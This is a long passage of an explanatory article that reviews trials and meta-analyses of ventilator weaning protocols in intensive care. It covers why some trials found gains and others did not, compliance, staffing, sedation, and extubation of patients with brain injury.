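In the 2011 version of the review, ten trials gave a *Q* of 37.7, where chance alone would have produced about 9. The excess of 28.7 was 76% of the total, so *I*-squared was 76%. By 2014 it had fallen to 67%, which means about two-thirds of the variation in results reflected real differences between the trials. *I*-squared does not measure how large those differences were. In the 2011 version, the estimates ranged from 62% less time on the ventilator to 58% more, although the 58% increase came from a trial of only 36 patients.

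Cochrane found no gain in neurosurgical units, but neither the type of unit nor whether staff or a computer ran the protocol explained the overall variation in results. A hospital that adopts a protocol therefore can't assume it will get the average 26% reduction.

Protocols did not clearly change how many patients died. If 31 of every 100 patients die in intensive care under usual care, an estimated 30 would die with a protocol (confidence interval 20 to 42). That estimate pools only six trials, with 651 patients. For reintubation, the figures are 10 in 100 under usual care and 8 with a protocol (5 to 12). According to Cochrane's summary, protocols caused no additional harm. The trials give some reassurance that earlier extubation did not lead to many more reintubations, but the interval for deaths is wide enough to include a large benefit or a serious harm.

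### What later reviews add

Two Japanese guidelines on acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, pooled overlapping sets of trials and reached similar results. *The clinical practice guideline for the management of ARDS in Japan* found that patients on a weaning protocol spent 21.5 fewer hours on the ventilator, across 12 trials, and needed fewer tracheostomies. *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021* found a reduction of about 29 hours. It also estimated 47 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in intensive care but 10 more per 1,000 in hospital overall, and either difference could be due to chance. It recommends protocols only weakly and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. No trial in either analysis enrolled only patients with this syndrome.

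*Nurse-led weaning protocols* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed protocols that nurses ran themselves. Across five studies, patients spent 1.78 fewer days on the ventilator (interval 0.48 to 3.08 days). They also left intensive care about two days earlier, a larger effect than the older trials had found. The review found no clear difference in reintubations or deaths.

The evidence behind these figures is weaker than Cochrane's. Only three of the six studies in the review were randomised trials, one of them with seven infants, and Wang and colleagues judged all three to be at high risk of bias. Two of the other studies compared patients on the protocol with patients the hospital had treated earlier, so any other improvement in care over those years would make the protocol look better. The effect on time on the ventilator also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain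 (*I*-squared was 82%).

Among children, the gain depended on the protocol. *Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* reports a saving of 1.2 days in a trial that combined a daily check with a breathing trial, and 1.5 days with weaning by computer. Another trial also used a daily check and a breathing trial but found no benefit. Its staff checked whether a child was ready only after turning the ventilator down to minimal settings, and the review suggests that this step in the protocol kept children on the ventilator longer.

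### Where the saved days came from

In Ely's trial, the protocol shortened the time between passing the screen and leaving the ventilator by two days. That is enough to account for the whole 1.5-day reduction in total time on the ventilator, so the protocol did not make patients recover sooner.

In the later analysis, Ely and colleagues found that the screen's result correctly predicted whether patients would come off the ventilator successfully in 81% of the usual-care group and 84% of the protocol group. The screen was about equally informative in both groups, but a pass led to a breathing trial and a message to the doctor only in the protocol group.

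The screen would have been a poor substitute for the doctors. Of the 88 patients who never came off the ventilator successfully, 29 had passed the screen. Doctors also successfully took 25 patients off the ventilator who had never passed it. Of these, 15 had failed on oxygen and ten on the breathing ratio. If doctors had relied on the screen alone, all 25 would have stayed on the ventilator. The breathing trial made up for some of the screen's mistakes in passing patients who weren't ready. About a fifth of the protocol patients who passed the screen did not pass a breathing trial within the next 48 hours.

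Patients can wait a long time because doctors rarely assess their readiness, even if doctors judge it well. If patients are equally likely to become ready on any day, a doctor who judges readiness perfectly but considers it only every fifth day would keep them waiting between zero and four days, or two on average. If a doctor instead considers it every day but wrongly decides that a share *m* of the ready patients should wait, the average wait is *m* ÷ (1 − *m*) days, assuming each day's mistake is independent of the last. This doctor would have to misjudge two-thirds of the ready patients every day to produce the same two-day average.

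That would be a lot of misjudgement, but some probably does occur. Blackwood and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors tended to underestimate a patient's chance of managing without the ventilator. The investigator's forecast that a patient had an 85% chance of doing so may have persuaded doctors who had already considered extubation and decided against it. Ely's trial can't distinguish these doctors from those who had not checked whether the patient was ready.

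Other evidence suggests that it matters a lot whether staff notice that a patient may be ready for weaning and act on it. In the 50-country study by Pham and colleagues, patients met basic criteria for weaning a median of three days after intubation, but the first attempt to separate them from the ventilator came at a median of five days. Once staff made an attempt, 65% of the patients were successfully off the ventilator within a day. Heavier sedation on the day patients first met the criteria was also associated with delay, and staff can change sedation. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from these figures how many patients would have succeeded if staff had tried earlier.

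The nurse-led studies support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to nurses who are already at the bedside, assess patients more often and can take the next step without waiting for an order. They also describe a Dutch study of 424 children in which a nurse-led protocol made no difference. Many of the children met the criteria for extubation at night, and the nurses recognised that they were ready, but the protocol could not save time because doctors preferred to wait until morning.

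Some of the waiting was unavoidable. In Ely's trial, patients who passed the screen within five days of intubation took an average of three more days to come off the ventilator, while those who first passed after ten days took eight. Some patients developed pneumonia or another complication after passing and then needed the ventilator. The delay may have harmed these patients, if an earlier attempt to take them off would have succeeded.

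Ending a delay is different from predicting more accurately, so the success of weaning protocols neither follows from Meehl's finding that formulas usually match or beat experts' forecasts nor confirms it. Meehl compared forecasts that an expert and a formula had each made about the same person, but a doctor who has not yet considered whether a patient can breathe alone has made no forecast. The breathing trial also gives the doctor new information, whereas Meehl was interested in how well people combine the information they have. Doctors could judge readiness better than any formula and still benefit from a protocol that made them do it every morning.

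### Could something else explain the gain?

Staff in a weaning trial always know which patients are on the protocol, because they have to carry it out. Ely and colleagues did not blind the patients or the people who measured the outcomes either. Time on a ventilator takes little judgement to record, but a doctor decides when ventilation ends, and a doctor who believed in the protocol might have ended it sooner for the patients on it. If doctors had simply taken these patients off the ventilator too early, more of them should have needed the tube back, and there is no sign of that in the pooled trials. Knowledge of the protocol could also have made the gain look smaller. Ely and colleagues randomised patients within the same units, so the same doctors probably treated both groups, and the prompts may have taught them to check their usual-care patients sooner.

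Protocol patients also received more attention. A nurse and a therapist watched them for two hours during the breathing trial, and then an investigator spoke to the doctor. Both groups had the daily screen, so it can't explain the difference, but the study could not show whether the breathing trial or the conversation mattered more. Ely and colleagues regard the screen, the breathing trial and the conversation as parts of one method and did not try to separate their effects.

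*Large scale implementation of a respiratory therapist-driven protocol for ventilator weaning* describes a year-long programme that ran without a research team at the bedside. It combined the same three parts, and therapists ran it without daily input from a doctor or a special weaning team. They completed 97% of the screens and interpreted 95% of them correctly. Doctors were slower to change. The share of cases in which they ordered a breathing trial rose from 46% to 65% over the year, and the surgical services lagged behind the medical ones. In Ely's trial, the breathing trial had started automatically, without waiting for a doctor's order. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from the automatic start and from the investigator's visits, and a hospital that adopted only the written checklist might gain less.

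The remaining possibility is that protocols looked good because usual care was poor. Marelich's trial is the most direct evidence. Its medical unit had no standard approach to weaning, while its surgical unit already managed ventilators in a standard way, and Blackwood and colleagues report that the reduction was statistically significant only in the medical unit. This comparison is only suggestive, because results can be significant in one unit and not in another even when the true effects are similar. But it fits the explanation by delay, since a protocol can help less where staff already check patients promptly.

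On this view, the gain in the early trials was real, but it reflected how long patients in those units had been waiting to come off the ventilator as much as the quality of the protocol. Usual care has since changed. Blackwood and colleagues had to exclude six trials from their 2011 review because the comparison group was also following a weaning protocol.

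## Why did weaning protocols make no difference in some units?

In 2004 a trial at Johns Hopkins Hospital tested almost the same protocol as Ely's and found no clear benefit. Krishnan and colleagues had even relaxed it slightly, halving the length of the breathing trial and no longer excluding patients who still needed drugs to support their blood pressure. Several trials in children, and trials of sedation protocols, also found little or no benefit.

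There are four common explanations when a trial finds that a weaning protocol made no difference, and a hospital deciding whether to adopt one needs to know which applies. Staff providing usual care may already do what the protocol says. Patients may already come off the ventilator so soon after they are ready that a protocol can save little time. Staff may not follow the protocol. Or the trial may be too small to detect a real gain.

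Trial size affects only whether researchers can tell a saving from chance. The other explanations concern the saving itself, which is roughly

hours saved = *c* × (*U* − *P*)

The time a weaning protocol saves depends on how long the average patient stays on the ventilator after becoming able to breathe alone, both under usual care and when staff follow the protocol, and on the share of patients for whom they follow it. If patients wait 30 hours under usual care and six under the protocol, following it for every patient saves an average of 24 hours per patient, and following it for 40% of patients saves about ten.

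### The trial at Johns Hopkins

Krishnan and colleagues enrolled 299 adults who needed a ventilator for at least a day. They assigned 154 to the protocol and 145 to usual care, according to whether the patient's hospital number was odd or even. Under usual care, doctors made all the decisions and nobody ran a scheduled screen. The protocol patients spent a median of 60.4 hours on the ventilator and the usual-care patients 68.0. If the protocol had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 61% of the time. Roughly three-quarters of each group came off the ventilator successfully. Deaths in hospital (36% with the protocol, 33% without) and returns to the ventilator (10% and 9%) were also similar.

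Poor compliance is an unlikely explanation. Staff screened patients on 86% of their days on the ventilator, measured the breathing ratio after 84% of the passed screens, and went on to a breathing trial in 88% of the cases where the ratio allowed it. Together, these rates gave a patient who was ready on a given day about a 64% chance of getting through all three steps. Compliance could have been better, but in Kollef's trial staff completed only about 60% of the screens and the protocol still produced better results. Doctors at Johns Hopkins withdrew only ten patients from the protocol.

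The possibility that the trial was too small is harder to dismiss. It had an 82% chance of detecting a saving of one full day, but Cochrane's average reduction of 26%, applied to a stay of 68 hours, would be about 18 hours. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, so detecting 18 hours as reliably would have taken about 530 patients, and detecting the 7.6 hours observed would have taken about 3,000. The result is evidence against a saving as large as the day and a half in Ely's trial, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

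Krishnan and colleagues also reviewed the charts of 50 usual-care patients to see how their doctors had weaned them. Some patients had breathing trials off the ventilator, others had the machine's support lowered in steps, and a few had both. Of the 34 who came off the ventilator, 65% did so after their first breathing trial, compared with 54% of those weaned under the protocol. The doctors shared no single method that could explain their speed, and nothing in the charts suggested that they were unusually aggressive.

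### More doctors, and a printed form

Krishnan and colleagues think a protocol may help when doctors are too busy with unstable patients to check the stable ones, but help less when there are enough doctors to check everyone. To explore this idea, they asked the researchers behind the three favourable trials how many doctors had worked in their units and for how many hours a day.

| Trial | Doctor-hours per bed per day | Typical time on the ventilator with the protocol |
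|---|---|---|
| Ely, 1996 | 3.5 | 25% shorter |
| Kollef, 1997 | 4.0 | 20% shorter |
| Marelich, 2000 | 4.7 | 45% shorter |
| Krishnan, 2004 | 9.5 | 11% shorter, easily due to chance |

The Johns Hopkins unit had 14 beds, so 9.5 doctor-hours per bed per day meant 133 doctor-hours a day, or an average of five or six doctors in the unit around the clock. With Ely's staffing, the same 14 beds would have had about two.

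This contrast rests on only four trials, which also differed in their patients and protocols. Among the three trials that favoured protocols, the one with the most doctors had the largest gain, whereas the explanation predicts the smallest, although staffing differed little among the three.

The second suggestion is that a printed form may have prompted the team at Johns Hopkins to discuss each patient's ventilator every morning. Junior doctors filled in the form daily, covering each of the body's main systems, and the team worked from it on rounds that lasted about three hours. The form did not mention weaning specifically, but none of the three earlier trials had used one like it. If it did prompt these discussions, usual care at Johns Hopkins already contained a simple rule, and the trial compared one prompt with another.

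Krishnan and colleagues call both suggestions speculation. They had not recorded the usual-care doctors' reasoning at the time, and those doctors may have weaned patients faster because they knew a trial was under way.

The protocol also added a delay before extubation. A median of 3.0 hours passed between the start of the last breathing trial and extubation for protocol patients, compared with 1.6 hours under usual care. Nurses whose patients had completed the one-hour trial were often reluctant to interrupt morning rounds, which ran from about eight to eleven, to ask for an order to remove the tube. Doctors who were interrupted tended to put off the decision until they reached that patient. When doctors had started a breathing trial themselves, they acted on the result promptly. The main comparison of 60.4 and 68.0 hours excludes this wait because the researchers measured only up to the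 start of the successful breathing trial.

Evidence from elsewhere makes the attention explanation more plausible. A protocol run by therapists shortened weaning even at Barlow Respiratory Hospital, which specialises in patients whom other hospitals have repeatedly failed to wean. Relias Media's *Protocol Weaning in ‘Unweanable’ Patients* credits "the hour-by-hour availability of decision-makers at the bedside" rather than the doctors' knowledge. *Mechanical ventilation in the ICU* (2008) found that staff spent far less time on weaning than was available, even with a generous definition of weaning. They did more weaning when a doctor had prescribed it and less on night shifts.

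### When nurses already do the protocol's work

The person making decisions at the bedside may be a nurse rather than a doctor. *A randomized trial of protocol-directed sedation management for mechanical ventilation* (Bucknall, Manias and Presneill, 2008) tested a sedation protocol in a 24-bed Australian unit. Heavy sedation can keep patients on the ventilator because they are too drowsy to breathe well, so a sedation protocol tells nurses how drowsy a patient should be and how to adjust the drugs. Among 312 adults, the median time on the ventilator was 79 hours with the protocol and 58 hours with usual care.

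That difference could be due to chance, but the trial largely rules out a useful gain. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, patients on the protocol came off the ventilator successfully at a rate 22% lower than the others, with a plausible range from 40% lower to 2% higher. That range excludes a substantial benefit, so having too few patients would not explain why the trial found none. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the protocol had little to add because the unit had many well-qualified nurses, and Australian nurses already take responsibility for much of ventilator management. Their trial best fits the first of the four explanations, that usual care already achieved what the protocol was meant to achieve.

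A larger American trial in children, published by Curley and colleagues in 2015, may have the same explanation. It enrolled 2,449 children with breathing failure in 31 units. Researchers randomly assigned 17 units to a protocol in which nurses adjusted sedatives towards a target and staff tested whether each child was ready for extubation. Children spent a median of 6.5 days on the ventilator in both groups. *Impact of Nurse‐Driven Analgesia and Sedation Protocols on Medication Exposure and Withdrawal* reports a typical daily opioid dose of 1.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight with the protocol and 1.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

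Similar doses could mean that the protocol units changed little or that the usual-care units were already cautious. *Sedation in Critically Ill Children with Respiratory Failure* favours the second explanation. Early sedation protocols for adults shortened time on the ventilator but later ones did not, and the review suggests that doctors had meanwhile learned to avoid heavy sedation. Doctors in children's units may have learned the same thing by the time protocols were properly tested there.

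Sedation may also not be what keeps most children on the ventilator. *Implementation Science in Pediatric Critical Care* reviewed 13 studies of changes to sedation practice in children's units, and in 11 of them the children received significantly less of at least one type of drug. Time on the ventilator fell in two of the 12 studies that measured it, rose in one and did not change significantly in nine.

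### When there is little delay to remove

Randolph, Wypij and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of mechanical ventilator weaning protocols on respiratory outcomes*, compared three ways of weaning 182 children from ventilators in ten North American hospitals. Weaning took a median of 1.6 days when clinicians followed a protocol to lower the ventilator's support, 1.8 days when the ventilator adjusted its support automatically, and 2.0 days when there was no protocol. Chance could easily have produced these differences.

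Randolph and colleagues point out that most children come off the ventilator within two days anyway, so a protocol has little time to save. The trial's design further limited the possible benefit, because only children who failed a test of readiness for extubation took part. Children who were ready but had gone unnoticed would have passed the test and come off the ventilator before being assigned to a group. In Ely's trial, most of the gain had come from such patients. Randolph's trial therefore tested whether a protocol speeds up the gradual reduction of support in children who still need it, and provides almost no evidence about the value of checking whether patients are ready.

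It also found that children who received more sedatives in the first 24 hours of weaning took longer to wean and were more likely to fail extubation. Sicker or more distressed children may need more sedation, so the drugs were not necessarily the cause. If they were, a protocol that adjusted only the ventilator would not have addressed an important source of delay.

In a more recent study of adults, there was even less delay for a protocol to remove. *Nurse-led evidence-based protocolized weaning for invasive mechanical ventilation patients in the ICU* (2025) reports that a protocol run by nurses cut average weaning time from 2.8 hours to 1.66. This reduction of about 40% is larger than Cochrane's average reduction in total time on the ventilator, but it saved only a little over an hour. Even a perfect protocol could not have saved more than 2.8 hours on average.

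### When the trial is too small

Small trials are a particular problem in children's intensive care. *Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units*, a review published in December 2025, covers seven trials with 11,742 children. Five of those trials enrolled between 30 and 260 children each, only 465 in total.

One of these trials, by Kishore and Jhamb in India, included 76 children. The usual-care group already received a daily readiness check and a breathing trial, and the protocol mainly added a second type of breathing trial. Children on the protocol spent about one day less on the ventilator, with a plausible range from 3.4 days less to 1.3 days more. Usual care was so similar to the protocol that a large benefit would have been surprising, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The lack of a clear difference could therefore be due to the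 similar care, the small sample, or both.

Safety is even less certain because the trials were small. Two trials of weaning by computer included 61 children in total, and their results are compatible with a risk of failed extubation anywhere from a third of the usual risk to nearly six times the usual risk. A hospital would be wrong to treat "no significant difference" in such a trial as evidence of safety.

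### When staff do not follow the protocol

*Large scale implementation of a respiratory therapist-driven protocol for ventilator weaning* describes a year-long hospital programme in which patients who passed the screen often did not go on to a breathing trial. This was because the 117 therapists needed a doctor's order before each trial, as Relias Media's *Ventilator Weaning by Protocol is Practical and Effective* explains. In a questionnaire, therapists described doctors who did not know the protocol and colleagues who did not consistently ask for the order. Some therapists moved between units too often to follow their patients. Doctors also gave specific reasons for holding particular patients back. Krishnan and colleagues report that the share of eligible patients who went on to a breathing trial varied between 10% and 81%.

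The programme had no usual-care group, so it cannot show how much time patients lost because of the missed breathing trials. SANDWICH, a trial in 18 British children's units, compared a protocol with usual care. All the units began with usual care and switched to the protocol at different times, in random order. Under usual care, senior doctors led weaning with little involvement from nurses. They generally turned the ventilator down slowly to very low settings before extubation, so there was probably some delay that a protocol could remove. The protocol introduced regular readiness screening by nurses, followed by a breathing trial, and sedation and ventilation targets set by the whole team on the daily round.

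*Effect of a sedation and ventilator liberation protocol versus usual care* (Blackwood, Tume and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 8,843 children likely to need a ventilator for more than a day. The median time to successful extubation was 64.8 hours with the protocol and 66.2 hours without it. Adjusting for hospital and calendar time, as the study's design requires, widened the gap to 6.1 hours. The adjusted difference was statistically significant, but Blackwood and colleagues call its clinical importance uncertain.

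The gain shrank to a size that chance could explain when Blackwood, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Co-ordinated multidisciplinary intervention to reduce time to successful extubation for children*, also adjusted for age, severity of illness and type of admission. More children needed breathing support through a mask or similar device after extubation (19%, up from 14%), and children stayed in hospital almost a day longer. The 2025 review had only the unadjusted figures. Combined with those from Curley's trial, they showed a difference in time on the ventilator of 0.02 days, or about half an hour.

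SANDWICH included enough children to detect a large benefit, so low compliance is a more likely reason that it did not find one. Staff in the typical unit carried out 74% of the daily screens but only 40% of the breathing trials due when a child met the criteria. Multiplying these rates suggests that a ready child had about a 30% chance on a given day of being screened and then given the trial, less than half the figure at Johns Hopkins.

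Many of the missing breathing trials were deliberate overrides. Blackwood and colleagues report that in about a quarter of cases, the recorded reason was to keep the tube in to protect the child's airway. In 15% the child was not conscious enough, and in 14% the child was due back in the operating theatre, which is a clear example of Meehl's broken leg. Staff attributed only about 10% to simple failure to follow the protocol.

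Interviews with 193 staff, reported in *Delivery of a novel intervention to facilitate liberation from mechanical ventilation* (Jordan, Tume and colleagues, 2023), suggest that the recorded reasons for missed breathing trials are incomplete. Staff described doctors who insisted on assessing every child themselves before the next step, and others who kept lowering the ventilator's settings gradually and used the breathing trial only as a final check. Junior doctors often refused to start a trial until a consultant, the senior doctor in charge, was available. Nurses had to write down why a trial had not taken place, but doctors sometimes gave no reason, and many nurses did not feel able to press them.

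The protocol also set no deadline for extubation after a child passed the breathing trial. Children who passed in the afternoon or evening often kept the tube until the next morning, and some had to wait because nobody had stopped their feeds in time. Jordan and colleagues think that firmer instructions about timing would have increased the effect. But consultants had accepted the protocol partly because it left their decisions to them, so a stricter version might have met more resistance.

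If poor compliance explains the small gain, units that followed the protocol more closely should have gained more, but the effect was nearly the same in units with low, middling and high adherence. This comparison doesn't show whether more breathing trials would have saved more time, because breathing trials counted for only one-seventh of the adherence measure. *From Framework to Toolkit* (2026) describes how the researchers ranked the units by average adherence, and Jordan and colleagues' figures show that this average combined seven percentages, including the share of staff who had completed the training. One unit ranked sixth of 17 although it carried out just 22% of the breathing trials that were due, while another carried out 45% and ranked third from last.

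Hospitals could try to raise the rate of breathing trials by measuring and rewarding it, but the measurements are easy to distort. *An Electronic Phenotype Series for Measuring Adherence* (King, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of hospitals where doctors earned a bonus for breathing trials. Rates rose in the hospitals that had been doing worst, largely because staff recorded more patients as ineligible. Records can also make compliance look worse than it is. King and colleagues checked an automated count against patients' charts and found that it had missed 22 of 78 breathing trials, mainly because therapists often did not record the change of ventilator setting when a patient failed the trial quickly.

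## Why did weaning protocols fail in patients with brain injury?

In most of the trials so far, staff had various reasons for setting a weaning protocol aside, but the neurosurgeons in one trial mostly had the same reason. In *Predictors of successful extubation in neurosurgical patients*, Namen, Ely and colleagues (2001) tested the kind of protocol that had worked in Ely's trial, this time with 100 neurosurgical patients over 14 months. As in Ely's trial, a study doctor told the neurosurgical team when any of the 49 protocol patients passed a breathing trial, and the team decided whether to take the tube out.

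Patients passed 167 breathing trials. After 126 of them (75%), the team did not try to extubate the patient that day, and the median delay was two days. The main reason, given in 84% of cases, was concern about the patient's "sensorium" (how awake and aware the patient was). Both groups spent a median of six days on the ventilator, and no other outcome differed. Cochrane's review also found no benefit in neurosurgical units.

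Compliance was low here, as it was in SANDWICH, the British trial in children's units. But the therapists here did the screens and the breathing trials, and the surgeons received the results but disagreed with them, so more reminders would probably have changed little.

### A lung test for patients with a brain problem

The man with pneumonia needed a breathing tube because his lungs could not take in enough oxygen. Many people with a head injury or a stroke need one even though their lungs work well enough, because they may be too deeply unconscious to cough up mucus, swallow saliva or stop the tongue from falling back and blocking the throat. Doctors call these abilities airway protection. A patient who lacks them can still pass a breathing trial, because the tube keeps the airway open throughout the test.

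*Ventilator Weaning and Extubation in Acute Brain Injury* (Al-Husinat, Araydah and colleagues) reports that extubation fails in 20% to 38% of patients with brain injury, compared with 10% to 15% of intensive care patients generally. Most of the failures come from poor airway protection, and the ratio of breathing rate to breath volume, which many protocols use, predicts these failures poorly. Changing the breathing trial would not help much either. Currents' *Spontaneous Breathing Trials as Predictors of Extubation Outcomes in Neurocritical Care* (2026) describes an analysis of 839 patients with brain injuries in which neither the type nor the length of the trial affected the chance of failure.

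Doctors usually measure consciousness with the Glasgow Coma Scale. It gives 1 to 4 points for opening the eyes, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement, so totals run from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). By convention, 8 or less means coma. A patient with a tube in the throat can't speak. Some studies give every such patient one point for speech, which caps the total at 11, while others give more to patients who can answer questions by following commands. The same patient can therefore score above a threshold in one study and below it in another.

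In Namen's trial, extubation succeeded in 75% of cases when the score was at least 8 and in 33% when it was lower. Each additional point raised the odds of success by 39%. Three more points would raise an even chance of success to about 73%.

A rule based only on lung function has to treat all of these patients alike, even though the surgeons could see a difference between them. If half of those who pass have a score of 8 or more, the best single forecast for the whole group is 54%, which is too low for one half and too high for the other.

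But the 33% figure covers only patients whose tubes were removed. If the surgeons chose the most promising of their drowsy patients, the others might have done even worse. The figure also doesn't measure what happened to patients while they waited.

### Was the surgeons' caution right?

Some of that caution came from a rule of thumb. Manno, Rabinstein and colleagues (2008), in *A prospective trial of elective extubation in brain injured patients*, describe a "dogma" that anyone with a coma score of 8 or less needs a tube to protect the airway. They trace it to records of head injuries, in which comatose patients without a tube inhaled fluid more often and did worse. Those records concerned whether to insert a tube soon after an injury, but doctors extended the conclusion to patients who had since become stable, for whom it had never been tested. The belief remains common. In a recent French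 survey cited by Al-Husinat and colleagues, 69% of intensive care doctors named impaired consciousness as a reason not to remove the tube, making it the most common reason given.

Coplin and colleagues challenged the rule of thumb in 2000 with a study of 136 patients with brain injuries in Seattle. They checked each day whether patients met a list of readiness criteria and recorded how long the breathing tube stayed in. Doctors removed the tube from 99 patients within 48 hours of readiness. The other 37 kept it for a median of three days after becoming ready, and one kept it for 19 days.

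| | Extubated within 48 hours | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 99 | 37 |
| Developed pneumonia | 21% | 38% |
| Median stay in intensive care | 3.8 days | 8.6 days |
| Median stay in hospital | 13.2 days | 19.9 days |

The delayed patients were also about twice as likely to die, though the plausible range ran from no difference to almost five times the risk. Reintubation rates were similar in both groups. Among patients with a coma score of 8 or less, 80% of extubations succeeded, a much higher rate than in Namen's trial.

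These figures suggest that the caution did harm, but doctors had chosen which patients would wait. Relias Media's *Implications of Extubation Delay in Brain-Injured Patients* notes that the delayed patients had lower coma scores, needed more care to keep their airways clear and had taken longer to become ready. Any of these could itself raise the risk of pneumonia. Suppose that half of patients with heavy secretions and a tenth of the others get pneumonia, regardless of when the tube comes out. If 70% of the delayed patients and 28% of the rest had heavy secretions, 38% of the delayed patients and 21% of the rest would get pneumonia. This is the same gap that Coplin and colleagues found, even though the delay causes no harm in this example.

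The timing of the pneumonias is better evidence. Of the 35 cases, 16 began before the patient met the readiness criteria, so a later delay can't have caused them. Excluding those patients, pneumonia developed in nine of the 32 delayed patients (28%) and ten of the 88 who weren't delayed (11%). The gap remains, and all nine cases in the delayed group began during the delay. Even so, pneumonia may have caused some of the delays, because a patient who develops it a day after becoming ready may keep the tube as a result.

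The similar reintubation rates are just as hard to interpret. Waiting may have had no benefit. But the delayed patients were sicker to begin with, so waiting may have lowered their risk to the same level as the other patients'.

A larger study published in 2025 has the same weakness, because doctors again decided which patients waited to be extubated. Among its 1,406 adults with brain injuries, those extubated on the day they first passed a breathing trial had more days alive and off the ventilator. Al-Husinat and colleagues take this as support for prompt extubation once a patient's consciousness and airway are adequate.

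Only random assignment can separate the effect of delaying tube removal from the reasons for the delay, and Manno and colleagues showed that such a trial was possible. They enrolled 16 patients with coma scores of 8 or less who had passed a breathing trial, had few secretions and still had a breathing tube only because of their level of consciousness. Eight had the tube removed early, and the other eight kept it until they became more alert or their doctor decided to try without it. The early group averaged 3.8 days on the ventilator and the delayed group 7.4. Three delayed patients got pneumonia, and no early patients did. One early patient needed the tube put back, probably because a device staff had placed in the nose caused bleeding.

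The trial had only eight patients in each group. The early group left hospital slightly more disabled on average, but they were also about ten years older, and either difference could be due to chance. Manno and colleagues estimated that a proper test of disability would need at least 64 patients per group. They had screened 493 patients over almost two years to find 16.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Early vs Delayed Extubation Yields Similar Stroke Recovery* reports on stroke patients who had a clot removed from an artery in the brain. Their breathing tubes were taken out either within six hours of the procedure or after a wait of up to 12 hours. Pneumonia was less common with early extubation (21.8% against 29.9%) and reintubation was more common (4.6% against 2.3%), but both differences could easily be due to chance. About as many patients in each group recovered their independence.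 Because the delay was so short, the result is weak evidence about patients who have been in a coma for a week.

The surgeons' caution was reasonable given what they knew in 2001, because a failed extubation can lower the oxygen and blood pressure that an injured brain depends on. Evidence since then suggests that a low coma score alone is a weak reason to keep a stable patient intubated, but no large randomised trial has confirmed this.

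### Adding what the protocol lacked

If the protocol failed because it ignored consciousness and the airway, the obvious fix is to include them. In *Rate of reintubation in mechanically ventilated neurosurgical and neurologic patients*, Navalesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2008) tested a protocol that also checked consciousness, cough and secretions. They randomly assigned 318 patients in an Italian hospital to this protocol or to the doctor's judgement alone. Within 48 hours, 5% of the protocol group were reintubated, compared with 12.5% of the other group. The protocol did not change time on the ventilator, time in intensive care, deaths or tracheostomies.

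The protocol in Ely's trial got patients off the ventilator sooner, whereas the Italian protocol made extubation safer without delaying it. The doctors in the Italian comparison group could also see whether a patient was drowsy or had a weak cough, yet more of their extubations failed. That fits Kuncel and colleagues' conclusion that people combine information poorly, although Navalesi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

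The result is fragile. If the protocol had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large almost 5% of the time, and the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to nearly a sixfold difference in the odds. Staff could have known which group the next patient would join, and the people recording the outcomes knew which group each patient was in. The trial also compared a whole protocol with no protocol, so it can't show that the added checks made the difference. That would have required a third group on a protocol with only the lung checks.

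Staff thought the protocol helped patients but increased their own workload. Nurses and physiotherapists were more positive than doctors about how it affected their roles.

*Protocol-directed weaning versus conventional weaning from mechanical ventilation for neurocritical patients* (Belenguer-Muncharaz, Díaz-Tormo and colleagues, 2023), a later Spanish study, shows how such a check can work. Patients needed a coma score of at least 9 before weaning began. After a successful breathing trial, staff scored the patient's airway on five items.

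| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times staff suctioned the airway in an eight-hour shift | None | One | Two | Three or more |
| Cough | Strong | Mild | Weak | Absent |
| Gag reflex | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Absent |
| Thickness of secretions | Liquid | Frothy | Thick | Dry |
| Colour of secretions | Clear | Brown | Yellow | Green |

Staff removed the tube if the total was 8 or less. A stroke patient with a weak cough (2), a moderate gag reflex (1) and clear, frothy secretions (1) that needed suctioning twice in a shift (2) would score 6 and have the tube removed. A doctor worried by the weak cough alone might have waited.

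Patients on the protocol spent a median of five days on the ventilator, compared with nine days for patients in usual care. Fewer of them had a tracheostomy (8% against 25%). Extubation failed about equally often in the two groups (18% and 17%). The main difference in the doctors' decisions was that nine usual-care patients had a tracheostomy without a trial of extubation, six of them because of a low level of consciousness. Every patient in the protocol group had a trial of extubation.

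The study can't show that the protocol caused these differences, because each doctor chose which method to use for which patient. The groups seem to have differed before the protocol could have had much effect. Protocol patients began their first breathing trial about two days sooner after going on the ventilator, but only about 15 hours of that difference arose after patients had met the criteria for weaning. Secretions caused five of the six failed extubations under usual care and one of the nine on the protocol. The airway score is unlikely to explain this, because patients on the protocol averaged 4 points, well within the limit, so the score probably held back few of them. Doctors may have preferred the protocol for patients with clearer airways. The study also stopped at 94 of a planned 218 patients because some investigators had moved to another hospital.

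In another study, hospitals introduced an extubation protocol for patients with brain injuries while also changing ventilation, feeding and antibiotics. Average time on the ventilator fell from 14.9 days to 12.6. Relias Media reports that reintubations rose from 9% to 13.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the hospitals made all these changes together, the effect of the extubation protocol can't be separated from the rest. Of the three revised protocols, only Navalesi's was tested in a randomised trial, and it was the only one that clearly reduced failed extubations.

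### Choosing the right input

The surgeons in Namen's trial were right that the protocol was incomplete, but they may have been partly wrong to see consciousness as the missing factor. Consciousness matters to extubation mainly because unconscious patients often can't protect their airways. Some can, however, and a rule could check for airway protection directly.

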